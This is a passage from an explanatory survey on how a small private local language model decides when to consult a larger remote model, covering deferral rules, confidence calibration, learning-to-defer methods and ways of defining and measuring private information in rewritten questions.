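# How a small AI model with private data decides when to consult a larger one

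## The setting: a small private model and a larger remote one

A language model is a program that continues a text it receives, and people use it to answer questions, draft letters and repair code. The strongest models run in data centres. Small ones can run on a laptop or a phone, but they are much weaker. Gemini Nano-2, a Google model with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), fits on a phone. In *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?*, Hartmann, Tran and colleagues (2024) tested it on school maths problems, where it reached only 11.3% of the score of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of the same family. Small models have improved since then, but people now try them on harder work. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a nine-billion-parameter model on reported issues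 in real software projects, and it solved 25.3% of them working alone.

*Privacy-R1* (2025) describes a dilemma for anyone with private data: sending a request to a strong remote model exposes the data, and keeping it on the device may mean a worse answer. A third option is to have the small model read the data, then write and send the large model a question that leaves out the private parts.

The *user* owns the data and makes the request. The *local model* runs somewhere the user trusts, usually on the user's own device. It may read everything, and it writes the final answer. The *remote model* is larger and stronger, and it receives only what the local model sends. The *operator* is the company or person who runs the remote model and can keep whatever is sent to it. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for concern: the operator may train later models on the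 text, and a breach of the operator's servers may expose it.

A *consultation* is one or more exchanges between the two models, and its *transcript* is everything the remote side sees during those exchanges. In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) judge privacy over the whole transcript rather than question by question, because a local model that gets stuck while carrying out the advice may reveal in a later message what it hid in its first.

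This arrangement appears in both programming and medicine. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the local model runs on the machine that holds the source code, does all the editing and testing there, and sends only questions to an outside model. In *PrivMeSA* (2026), the local model manages a hospital patient's case and consults a team of remote specialist models, each of which has only the information it receives and can request more.

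### Two requests

Two invented requests show how far apart the cases can be.

A tenant who is behind on her rent asks her phone to write a letter to her landlord. She types in her name, his name, the flat's address, the 640 euros she owes and the name of the employer who cut her hours. A good letter needs the right tone and a sensible proposal for paying in instalments. The remote model can supply both without any of those five details, because the local model can add them back afterwards.

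A patient who takes an HIV drug asks whether a medicine his doctor has just prescribed is safe to take with it. The local model can remove his name from the question but has to keep the drug's name, because the answer depends on it, and that name nearly reveals the diagnosis. If the question mentions only "other medicines", the reply will be either some general warnings or a very long list of specific ones, which a weak model then has to search without a mistake.

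*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) calls a sensitive detail *essential* if the task needs it and *non-essential* if it doesn't. A peanut allergy, for example, is essential to a question about snacks for a hike but not to one about a script that renames files. By this definition, the patient's drug is essential and the tenant's details are non-essential. Sending a non-essential sensitive detail is *over-disclosure*, and cutting an essential one is *over-removal*.

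It is hard to say how often real users put needless private details into their requests. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier count of 2,849 such requests among 11,305 conversations, about 25%. They searched some 50,000 requests from real users themselves and found 656, just over 1%. Both sets of conversations had already been filtered, and another language model made the selection in the second case, so neither figure is a rate for users in general.

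### The task in symbols

Li and colleagues named the problem *privacy-conscious delegation* and defined it. A system has a trusted but weaker local model and an untrusted but stronger remote one. It receives a request q containing private items p1, p2, ..., pn. It must return the best answer r it can, using either model or both, while revealing as little private information as possible to the remote model. If it consults the remote model, it sends a rewritten question q' in place of q. The remote model replies to q', and the local model, which still has q, uses the reply to produce r.

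| Symbol | In the tenant's case | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| q | her request, with all the details | user, local model |
| p1 to pn | her name, the landlord's name, the address, the sum, the employer (n = 5) | user, local model |
| q' | a request for a polite letter from a tenant who is behind with the rent and proposes instalments, with blanks for the details | local model, remote model, operator |
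| remote reply | a letter with blanks | local model, remote model, operator |
| r | the finished letter | user, local model |

Two scores measure the result. Leakage is the share of the private items that survive into the rewritten question:

Leak(q') = (number of items p1, ..., pn present in q') / n

If the local model fails to remove the landlord's name, one item in five gets through and the leakage is 20%. Another language model judges whether each item got through. Li and colleagues had five people check the judge's scores for 50 questions, and the majority agreed with it 86% of the time.

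Quality is harder to score. The judge usually compares r with the strong model's answer to the unaltered request and decides whether r is at least as good. Judges of this kind can favour an answer because of its position, so the judge sees the pair in both orders. If it gives the first answer the same verdict both times, the two answers count as equal. People agreed with this judge less often than with the other judge: 70.8% of the time when it found the weaker model's answer worse, and 65.4% when it found that answer at least as good. A difference of a few points in quality between two systems therefore deserves some suspicion.

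The leakage formula can score a necessary disclosure worse than a mistake. Suppose the patient's list has two items, his name and his HIV drug. The best useful question leaks one of them, for a score of 50%. The tenant's question scored only 20%, even though the local model made a mistake only in that case. The formula gives a surname and a diagnosis the same weight and cannot mark an item as necessary. It also counts only listed items. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) warn in *Beyond Direct Identifiers* that a combination of ordinary traits can still identify a user after every listed identifier is removed. The original definition covers a single request with no follow-up, so it excludes the hospital's specialist models, which request more information.

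### Four decisions

The local model has to decide whether to ask at all. The definition allows it to answer alone, but the early systems made little use of that option. PAPILLON, which Li and colleagues built for the task, sends a question for every request, and Hartmann and colleagues assume that asking always helps. A *deferral rule* determines whether the local model answers alone or passes a question on. The rule also affects privacy, because asking itself reveals information. *AVEC* (2025) treats the fact of asking as something to protect, because someone watching the network can see the pattern of traffic between the device and the cloud even when the messages are encrypted.

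A local model can consult the larger one at the start, after a failed attempt, or halfway through a task. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the local model chooses when to do so during a repair. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Seek Help*, also train a small model to call on a larger one during a task. Waiting should lead to a better question, since the local model has by then seen what goes wrong. But it has also read more private material, any of which can end up in the question.

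Deciding what to ask means choosing q', which can disclose too much or leave out too much. A model can reduce its total disclosure by asking less often, without asking better questions. Jiang and colleagues added a privacy instruction to their untrained local model and found that it consulted less often, while the average question disclosed no less than before. They call this *privacy by silence*. Suppose a model consults on 10 tasks in 100 and leaks four names each time, for a total of 40. If it consults on only 5 tasks, the total falls to 20, although each question still leaks four names. Jiang and colleagues therefore report both the share of runs with at least one consultation and the average disclosure per question sent.

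Finally, the local model has to decide how much weight to give the reply, because even strong models make mistakes. In the study by Hartmann and colleagues, the large model got 87.8% of the maths problems right, so roughly one in eight of its answers was wrong. The remote model also answers q' rather than the user's original question, q. Suppose the patient has kidney disease, and the local model left that out as just another private detail. The reply can then be correct for q' but dangerous for the patient. Only the local model has the information to notice this, and it may not, because it asked for help with a problem that was beyond it.

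### How this differs from a cascade or a router

Many systems share work between small and large models, usually to save money. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes two forms. A *router* picks one model to answer based on the request. A *cascade* lets a small model try first and calls a larger one if the attempt looks poor. Both are designed to get the best trade-off between performance and cost.

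Once either decided that the small model couldn't handle the tenant's letter, it would forward the request unchanged, with the names, the address and the debt. Hartmann and colleagues criticise cascades in general for this. They kept the cascade but made it minimise leaked information instead of the cost of running the models.

That substitution makes the problem harder in three ways. First, anyone can estimate the price of a call beforehand from the number of *tokens*, the word fragments by which operators charge, but leakage is harder to estimate because it depends on what the question contains and what its reader already knows. Second, an unnecessary call wastes only a little money, while a diagnosis can't be taken back once it has been sent. Third, the larger model in a cascade usually does better than the smaller one because it gets the whole request, but a remote model that works from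 q' may do worse than the local model would have done alone.

A question that costs little to send can still reveal private information. *Learning to Ask* (2026) trains a small model to write compact, targeted questions that keep the bill down. For the patient, the most compact question would contain little more than the two drug names, which hides nothing that matters. Protecting privacy can also raise the bill. For PAPILLON's 237 test requests, asking the remote model directly cost 6.3 cents, while going through the local one cost 7.6 cents because the replies got longer, even though the questions got shorter.

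### The usual assumptions

Work on delegation usually assumes that the user's device is safe. Wang and colleagues assume that every local component behaves as intended, and they do not consider compromised devices. *AVEC* excludes malware and side channels, which leak information through things like timing. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists both among the dangers for a chatbot on a user's device.

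Prompts to a local model can also be exposed without an attack on the operating system. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, planted a random code in each prompt, ran ordinary consumer software for local models, and then searched for the code. They recovered prompts from the computer's memory after the model had finished, and they found applications that save prompts to disk in plain text. In llama.cpp, a program that runs models locally, a flaw let one logged-in client restore another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials. They also counted 32,723 installations of Ollama, a similar tool, that anyone on the internet could reach. Someone who is the only user of a laptop and keeps the software closed to the network is not exposed to other clients. But other programs running under the same account, which can include a browser extension, can still read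 the traces in memory and on disk.

The usual assumption is that the remote side is *honest but curious*, meaning that it answers properly but may store and analyse everything it receives. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) argues that a cloud provider has an economic reason to be honest, because it depends on its customers' trust and any tampering that came to light would destroy that trust. This argument is weaker when tampering is hard to detect. The threat model in *AEX* (2026), a scheme for attaching signed proofs to the replies of hosted models, includes an intermediary that silently rewrites the request or misstates which model answered, and a user who gets a plausible reply from a cheaper model would struggle to notice. Even an operator that runs its model exactly as promised can pass on a wrong answer, and the proofs in *AEX* don't certify that a reply is true.

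Papers differ in what they assume an "honest but curious" remote model can do. Wang and colleagues assume it can use the whole transcript to infer what the user was trying to do. Jiang and colleagues use the same term, but they exclude such inference and count only the names, paths and code that the question repeats word for word. Hartmann and colleagues assume the remote side has much more information. They give it one complete original problem and 100 disguised questions, then test how often it can identify the question that came from that problem. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time. When the local model had replaced the names and numbers in maths problems, only 1.2% of those details leaked, but the remote side still identified the right question 53.8% of the time.

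## How the small model judges whether it can answer alone

When a patient asks his phone about his HIV drug, the phone has no correct answer to check its reply against, so a deferral rule has to use an estimate of how likely the local model is to be right. That estimate comes from the model's own behaviour or from its record on earlier questions.

A well-calibrated confidence estimate can still be useless for choosing which questions to pass on. If a model gets 62% of questions right and reports 62% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore measure both calibration and how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. To calculate *expected calibration error*, they group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the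 gaps. They measure separation with *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Signals in the model's own answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the signal that takes the least computation is the probability it gave to its answer. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two most probable answer labels in multiple-choice questions. A model that gives B 0.48 and D 0.41 has a gap of only 0.07 and counts as unsure. Another common measure is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

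Entropy can fail completely in very small models. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models with 360 million to about a billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and test, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits. The models tended to skip reasoning and answer with a letter or a "yes" at a probability above 0.999, whether the answer was right or wrong.

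Asking the same model several times can reveal uncertainty that the token probabilities don't show. The system samples several answers with some randomness, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups, called the *semantic entropy*. In one of Mudgal's examples, a half-billion-parameter model answered D with a token entropy of zero. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five different answers. That was above the cut-off of 1.343 bits, so the system passed the question to a three-billion-parameter model, which correctly answered B.

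This signal depends on the model being inconsistent when it is wrong. Gemma3-1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model, repeatedly gave the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and the signal never flagged a question as uncertain. Mudgal also reports accuracy gains of up to 50 points from passing uncertain questions to a larger model, but these figures are very noisy. He used only 20 to 50 questions per test, and the same small model working alone scored 70% on one test in one run and 40% in another. One model scored 0% on questions with two options, where guessing would give 50%, probably because the scoring missed answers in an unexpected format.

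Sampling is also slow. Mudgal's system used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. But if the samples stay on the user's device, they use only time and battery, and the operator learns nothing from them.

A third option is to ask the model how sure it is, but small models judge this badly without special training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It also found that entropy from a single pass distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, notes that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can make calibration even worse.

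Training can also improve stated confidence if it rewards accurate estimates. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The squared error, or *Brier score*, is one such rule. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.30 when it states 1.0 and 0.21 when it states 0.7, which is the lowest possible.

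Such training also reduces calibration error on new kinds of question, but the error remains larger than on familiar ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sampled several answers and averaged the confidence stated in those that agreed. Training cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar data and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on unfamiliar data. The trained model was still slightly worse on unfamiliar questions than the untrained model was on familiar ones.

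A system can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability the model assigns to "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared this check with the average likelihood of the answer's tokens on school science questions. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the check cut the calibration error from 0.134 to 0.064. For a larger model, with eight billion parameters and distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it only reduced the error from 0.383 to 0.339. An average error of 34 points is far too large for any rule that treats the probability as the actual chance that the answer is correct.

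Researchers have not settled which of these signals works best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probability is better, and finds that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are the same.

### Trained predictors and special tokens

Developers can also train a predictor to estimate whether the local model will answer a question correctly. They run the model on questions with known answers, mark each attempt right or wrong, and fit the predictor to the marks. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this with simple linear classifiers that read the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes while processing the question, before it starts to answer. The device can then decide whether to consult the larger model without first spending time on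 an attempt.

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) builds the predictor into the model. It adds two tokens to the vocabulary, "confident" and "unconfident". In the training data, the confident token follows the model's right answers and the unconfident token follows its wrong ones. The trained model produces one of the two after each answer, and the system uses their probabilities as the confidence score.

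Each of these scores needs a threshold suited to the local model. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) covers more than 1,500 settings for passing questions from a device to a stronger model. The spread of uncertainty scores depended more on the small model and the scoring method than on the test data, so a general calibration set could provide a reasonable threshold for a new task. But if the scores barely change as questions get harder, the model is overconfident on the hard ones.

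### Chow's rule

Given a trustworthy confidence score, the simplest deferral rule is more than fifty years old. C. K. Chow studied it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an item. Let p be the chance that the local model is right, count a wrong answer as a loss of 1, and let c be the fixed cost of passing the question on. Answering alone has an expected loss of 1 − p, and passing it on costs c. So the system should pass the question on when 1 − p > c, which is the same as

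p < 1 − c

If passing a question on carries a penalty of 0.3, the local model should answer only the questions it is at least 70% likely to get right.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Suppose a local model gives its answers a 0.9 probability of being correct on questions that it gets right half the time. If c is 0.3, the model keeps all of these questions, and its expected loss on each is 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it would have been if the model had passed them on.

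### Why low confidence is not enough

Even with perfect calibration, Chow's rule has a blind spot when there is a particular model at the other end. It treats passing on as one fixed cost, although the remote model may be excellent on one question and hopeless on another. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for two fixed models. It asks when

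(chance that the remote model is right) − (chance that the local model is right) > c

Here c covers only the penalty for asking the remote model, since the first term already includes that model's errors. Two invented questions show the difference.

| | Local model right | Remote model right | Gain from asking | Ask if local confidence is below 0.5 | Ask if the gain exceeds 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
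| Question A | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| Question B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | no | yes |

Each rule sends one of the two questions to the larger model. The threshold of 0.5 sends A, which raises the chance of a right answer on A only from 0.40 to 0.42, and keeps B, so the expected number of right answers is 0.42 + 0.60 = 1.02. The comparison sends B, which raises the chance on B from 0.60 to 0.95, and keeps A, so the expected number is 0.40 + 0.95 = 1.35.

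Confidence alone is enough in some cases. If the remote model has the same chance q of being right on every question, the comparison becomes a fixed threshold: ask when p < q − c. Chow's rule is the case where q = 1. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold does as well as the comparison whenever ranking questions from lowest to highest local confidence gives the same order as ranking them from largest to smallest gain from asking. Questions A and B do not meet this condition.

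In practice, the small model's confidence can be a poor guide to when it should consult the larger one. The larger model may be a specialist that is strong on some topics and worse than the small one on others. Some questions may have unreliable labels, so both models score at chance and consulting the larger one doesn't help. The small model may also face questions that differ from those on which its confidence was meaningful.

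Hossen and colleagues tested how well a small model's low confidence picks out the errors that a larger model corrects. They paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same families, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.705 for sorting texts by topic, 0.612 for reading comprehension and 0.510 for a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. When the system sent half the questions to the larger model, choosing them by low confidence beat choosing them at random by 2.5 to 5.6 points on topic sorting and 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension. On the hard test, only one of the three model families showed a reliable gain, of 1.1 points.

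On the hard test, some of the small models' errors were worth passing to the larger model. Sending the best possible set of questions would have reached 33% to 36% accuracy, while choosing the same number by the small models' confidence reached 20% to 25%. The small models were often very confident in wrong answers, so their confidence was a poor guide to which questions to send.

These results may be too pessimistic for a phone that consults a model in a data centre. The larger models from the same family were small enough to run on many devices, and they answered fewer than 30% of the questions on the hard test correctly. With a remote model that corrected nearly every mistake, q would be closer to constant, which is the condition that makes a threshold sufficient. Overconfidence would still be a problem, because the local model wouldn't consult the remote one when it had high confidence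 in a wrong answer.

A single threshold can also treat users unequally. Hossen and colleagues found that the share of questions passed to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. In a private system, speakers of some languages would send far more of their questions off the device than others. Giving each language the same quota removed the gap with little loss of accuracy.

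### Estimating the remote model's chance without asking

The comparison rule requires an estimate of the remote model's chance of success before the local model has sent it anything. The usual solution is to learn this from old questions. Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on questions with known answers and record which model got each one right. The difference is 1 if only the larger model was right, −1 if only the smaller one was, and 0 otherwise. They then train a small predictor to estimate that difference from the question alone. When a new question arrives, the system checks whether the predicted difference exceeds c.

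Two variants use more detailed information than a record of right and wrong answers. One trains on the difference between the probabilities the two models gave the correct answer. The other predicts the larger model's top probability and subtracts the local model's actual confidence. Both need probabilities from the larger model, which many commercial services don't provide. The record of right and wrong needs only the answers, and developers can collect it using public questions, which don't expose anyone's data.

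Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the choice inside the model. They add one more output, "defer", next to the possible answers, and train all the outputs together. The loss for each example is

−log(score of the correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(score of "defer")

The scores sum to 1. If the expert was wrong, only the first term counts, so the model learns to answer. If the expert was right, the training rewards both answering correctly and deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal score for each answer is its chance of being correct, and the ideal score for "defer" is the expert's chance of being right, each divided by 1 plus the expert's chance. For question B this gives 0.60 / 1.95 = 0.31 for the best answer and 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.49 for "defer", so the model defers. For question A the scores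 are 0.28 and 0.30, and the model defers again because this version has no penalty for asking. They note that a penalty is easy to add.

They also argue against training the answering model first and the deferral rule afterwards. A small model has limited capacity, so if the expert handles one group of cases perfectly, the small model should use its capacity on the rest. In their constructed example, a simple classifier trained alone to fit both groups can't separate the classes in either. With joint training, it leaves one group to the expert and fits the other well.

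A local model may be able to predict how well a model it can't inspect will do. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that language models have no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness over predicting another model's. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) used one model's internal representations to predict how several models would do on maths problems. A forecasting result partly conflicts with these findings. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), most small models got the best results when they, or a model of the same size, chose which tasks to send to a much larger one. So it is reasonable to put the predictor in the local model, even if that model has no advantage in predicting its own correctness.

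Any such predictor fails when conditions no longer match its training data, for example when the user asks a kind of question that the data lacked or the operator replaces the remote model with a new version.

Private data can also lead to overestimating the remote model's chance of success. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert with information that the model lacks, but in delegation the remote model has less information than the local one. The decision must therefore use the remote model's chance of answering the rewritten question q' correctly, whereas a record built from complete questions measures its chance on the original question q. Suppose question B is the patient's, and the remote model's chance is 0.95 only if it sees the name of his HIV drug. If q' mentions only "other medicines" and the chance falls to 0.55, the remote model is less likely to be right than the local one, at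 0.60. A predictor trained on complete questions would still favor asking the remote model. Training it on rewritten questions would fix this, as long as they were rewritten in a similar way to those in actual use.

### Deciding in mid-answer

A model often shows signs of trouble only after it has started. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a preprint from August, treats the decision as one to repeat at every step. The system keeps a running estimate B of the chance that the local model's finished answer will be right, and updates it with each new token's entropy or a similar signal. In the basic rule, it asks at step t if

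B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the larger model's chance of being right, γ the cost of asking, L the cost of a wrong answer, T the total number of steps and κ the cost of each step. At the last step, the formula reduces to the comparison rule with a constant q. At earlier steps, the final term raises the threshold because finishing alone would still incur the cost of the remaining steps.

The basic rule ignores the value of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ/L is 0.15 and the local model starts with a 60% chance of being right. The threshold at the first of 40 tokens is 0.828, so the rule immediately sends 62% of questions to the larger model. A better version works backwards from the last step, comparing asking now with waiting one more token. Its threshold stays below 0.1 until the end, when it jumps to 0.75. This version got 96.0% of answers right and asked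 the larger model on 40% of questions, while the basic rule got 93.4% right and asked on 68%. Both accuracies are higher than a real pair of models would reach, because the simulated larger model is equally good on easy and hard questions.

Shaikh also proves a limit on *regret*, the extra expected cost compared with a decision based on the true probability:

regret ≤ L × (average distance between the estimated and the true B)

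If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and the estimates are off by 0.05 on average, the regret is at most 0.05. This bound holds only at the basic rule's threshold, where asking and finishing alone have the same expected loss. At any other threshold, a small error can cause a large regret. For example, with the simulation's loss values and a threshold of 0.5 at the last step, the regret is 0.26 when the true chance is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51.

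A further guarantee, on how much labelled data the estimate needs, requires more assumptions. The signals must be independent of each other among correct answers, and likewise among wrong ones. The local model's overall success rate must be known, and no range of signal values may be too rare. Real tokens violate the independence condition, since each depends on those before it. Neither guarantee helps when the model is confidently wrong, because its estimates are then far from the truth. When Shaikh gave 30% of the simulated failures the signals of a success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help less often.

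His test on real models used 257 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 62.3% of them alone, and a seven-billion-parameter model solved 80.9%. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks the small one failed, and failed the other 43. So even perfect choices about when to consult the larger model would have solved only 83.3% of the tasks.

The system estimated its chance of success from running averages of entropy, token probability and the gap between the top two tokens. The estimate's AUC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so early decisions are based on a less reliable estimate. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% of all tasks. Handing over a random 37% would have solved about 69%, so using the estimate raised the success rate by between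 five and six percentage points.

The system reached about 75% while generating 30.2% fewer tokens than one that let the small model finish every answer first. That count weights tokens from both models equally, which favors any method that hands over early. Shaikh tested one pair of models in a single run, and only with a fixed threshold. The backward-working rule, the main theoretical contribution, has not yet been tested on real models, and neither has his prediction that the advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse.

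The small model can also learn to hand over partway through an answer. *PyroDash* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave a four-billion-parameter model a special token that means "hand over". When the model produces the token, the system stops it and sends the question and the reasoning so far to a much larger model, GLM-5.2, which finishes the answer. Like an ordinary cascade, the system forwards the request unchanged, so a version that protects private data would have to rewrite both the question and the reasoning first.

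The training has three stages. The model first learns a representation of the new token, then imitates examples in which the token appears only for problems it had failed. Finally, it practises with the larger model attached and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus λ times the cost relative to using the larger model alone. A higher λ increases the penalty for consulting the larger model. Lyu and colleagues tested the trained model on five sets of maths problems.

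| System | Average accuracy | Questions handed over | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 28.4% | 0% | $2.26 |
| Small model after two stages, alone | 46.3% | 0% | $1.32 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.6 | 54.6% | 1.2% | $1.78 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.1 | 55.3% | 5.8% | $4.71 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.05 | 64.0% | 97.5% | $39.29 |
| GLM-5.2 alone | 57.7% | 100% | $49.36 |

At λ = 0.6 the small model does impressively well but almost never consults the larger one, so most of its improvement over the untrained model must come from getting better at maths during training. At λ = 0.05 it almost always asks and beats the larger model alone, perhaps partly because each model had its own limit of 8,192 tokens, which let the pair reason for longer. Between 0.05 and 0.1 the share of questions handed over drops from 97.5% to 5.8%. This looks more like a switch from almost always asking to almost never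 asking than a fine judgement about each problem. Lyu and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not check whether the small model hands over at the point where its reasoning goes wrong.

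## What counts as private information in a question

A deferral rule based only on whether answers are right or wrong treats every question as equally harmless to send. To take privacy into account, the local model must know which parts of a question are private. Researchers have defined private information in three ways: by listing types of identifier, such as names and addresses; by whether the remote model needs the detail for the task; and by what a reader could work out from the question as a whole. All three definitions have trouble with questions like the patient's, where the private fact is what he needs to ask about.

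### Lists of identifiers

Under the simplest definition, a detail is private if it belongs to a listed type, such as names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, finds these details with rules and a trained name recogniser, and replaces each one with a placeholder. The usual measure of leakage is the share of these details that remain in the question, as in PAPILLON's score. Detection takes little computing power, and anyone can check the count against the text.

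In the tenant's letter, such a tool would catch the two names and the address. It might also catch the 640 euros and the employer, depending on its list, but the list probably wouldn't include being behind with the rent. The patient's question is harder because the tool would let the HIV drug through and record no leak if its list left out medicines, but would make the question useless by removing the drug if the list included them.

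People can also disclose a lot about themselves without using any identifier. For *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li and colleagues collected 166 real requests in which users described themselves, and an NVIDIA detector found no identifiers in some of them. Hartmann and colleagues ran into a related problem with their maths questions, so they measure both an entity leak (names and numbers left in the disguised question) and a mapping leak (matching a disguised question to its original).

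### Need to know

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed *contextual integrity*, the view that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of its context. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information passes. For example, a patient tells his pharmacist which medicines he takes, on the understanding that she will keep it to herself. If she tells his employer, the information is the same, but the recipient and the condition have changed, so she has broken the norm.

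Huang and colleagues apply this to delegation. The sender is the user, the recipient is the remote model, and the transmission principle is task necessity, which means the local model may send a detail only if the remote model needs it to help with the task. They built DelegateCI-Bench to test systems against this rule. It contains 3,167 requests, each with a list of essential details and a list of sensitive but non-essential ones.

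Huang and colleagues wrote most of the 2,217 general requests by starting from the answer key. A program picked a subject area, a type of task, some sensitive details and the person they concern, and set which details were essential. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a natural request around them. GPT-4o read only the finished request and sorted the details again. The researchers kept the request if the two sortings largely matched, which happened about 85% of the time. They added 345 real requests that GPT-4o had labelled. The other 950 requests are medical exam questions, in which GPT-4o marked the facts that determine the answer and added personal details that don't affect it.

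This method produces many labels with little effort, but the labels reflect the designers' own norms. A fixed table determines which types of task can have essential sensitive details. Translation and summarising tasks never can, so the synthetic requests include nothing like a hospital letter whose diagnosis must appear in the translation. For letters and messages, the table always marks a name as essential, so it would include the landlord's name in the tenant's letter, even though the remote model can write to "[landlord]" and the phone can fill in the name. This label is based on what the finished letter must contain, rather than on what the remote model needs, as the stated rule requires. A rewriter trained on such labels learns to send names that it could have withheld.

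Huang and colleagues compared four ways of preparing the question for GPT-4o, the remote model. The first two were Presidio and PAPILLON. The third, PUFT (Ngong and colleagues, 2025), prompts a local model to sort the details before rewriting the question. The fourth was a three-billion-parameter rewriter that Huang and colleagues trained on the two lists. The results below are for a seven-billion-parameter local model, except for Presidio, which returns GPT-4o's reply directly.

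| Method | General: questions leaking a non-essential detail | General: essential details kept | Medical: questions leaking a non-essential detail | Medical: essential details kept | Medical: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% | 95.3% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 80.6% | 59.0% |
| PUFT | 7.6% | 50.1% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 59.8% | 4.2% | 71.0% | 62.0% |

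Presidio missed some private information in nine out of ten general requests, because its list doesn't cover much of what people overshare. PUFT removed most of the evidence from the medical questions, and the system did little better than the local model alone, which got 47.3% right. GPT-4o got 79.5% right when it saw the full questions, so even the best method lost much of the benefit of consulting the larger model.

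The trained rewriter had the best medical accuracy of the three systems that rewrite with a language model. But Presidio beat it in all three medical columns, presumably because the planted details were mostly types that Presidio recognises. With a different, eight-billion-parameter local model, the trained rewriter reached 66.7% and moved slightly ahead of Presidio. The medical set is still a weak test of whether a system understands what a question needs, because Presidio did so well with no understanding of the task.

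A second evaluation gave a much worse picture of privacy. GPT-4o-mini checked the rewritten questions for leaks of any kind, including combinations of clues that point to a small group of people. It found at least one leak in 68.4% of the trained rewriter's questions. It found a revealing combination in 39.6%, compared with 50.8% for PAPILLON. GPT-4o-mini could also count details that the task needed as leaks, and Huang and colleagues don't report checking its judgments against human ones, so 39.6% isn't the share of users whom someone could identify. But a rewriter can remove nearly every non-essential detail on its list and still leave a question that points to one person.

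### What a reader can infer

Suppose a man in a town of 40,000 asks about sick pay. His question mentions the town, his trade, his age group and a medical condition, but no name. One in 500 people in the town has his trade, one in ten is in his age group, and one in eight has the condition.

| Detail added | Share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Town | – | 40,000 |
| Trade | 1 in 500 | 80 |
| Age band | 1 in 10 | 8 |
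| Condition | 1 in 8 | 1 |

Multiplying the shares like this assumes that the traits are *independent*, meaning that each is as common among the people left as in the whole town. If the trade damages backs and the condition is back pain, half of the eight might have it, leaving four people instead of one. The result is also an average. Even if exactly eight people match the first three details, and each of the other seven has a one-in-eight chance of having the condition, the chance that none of them has it is only 39%.

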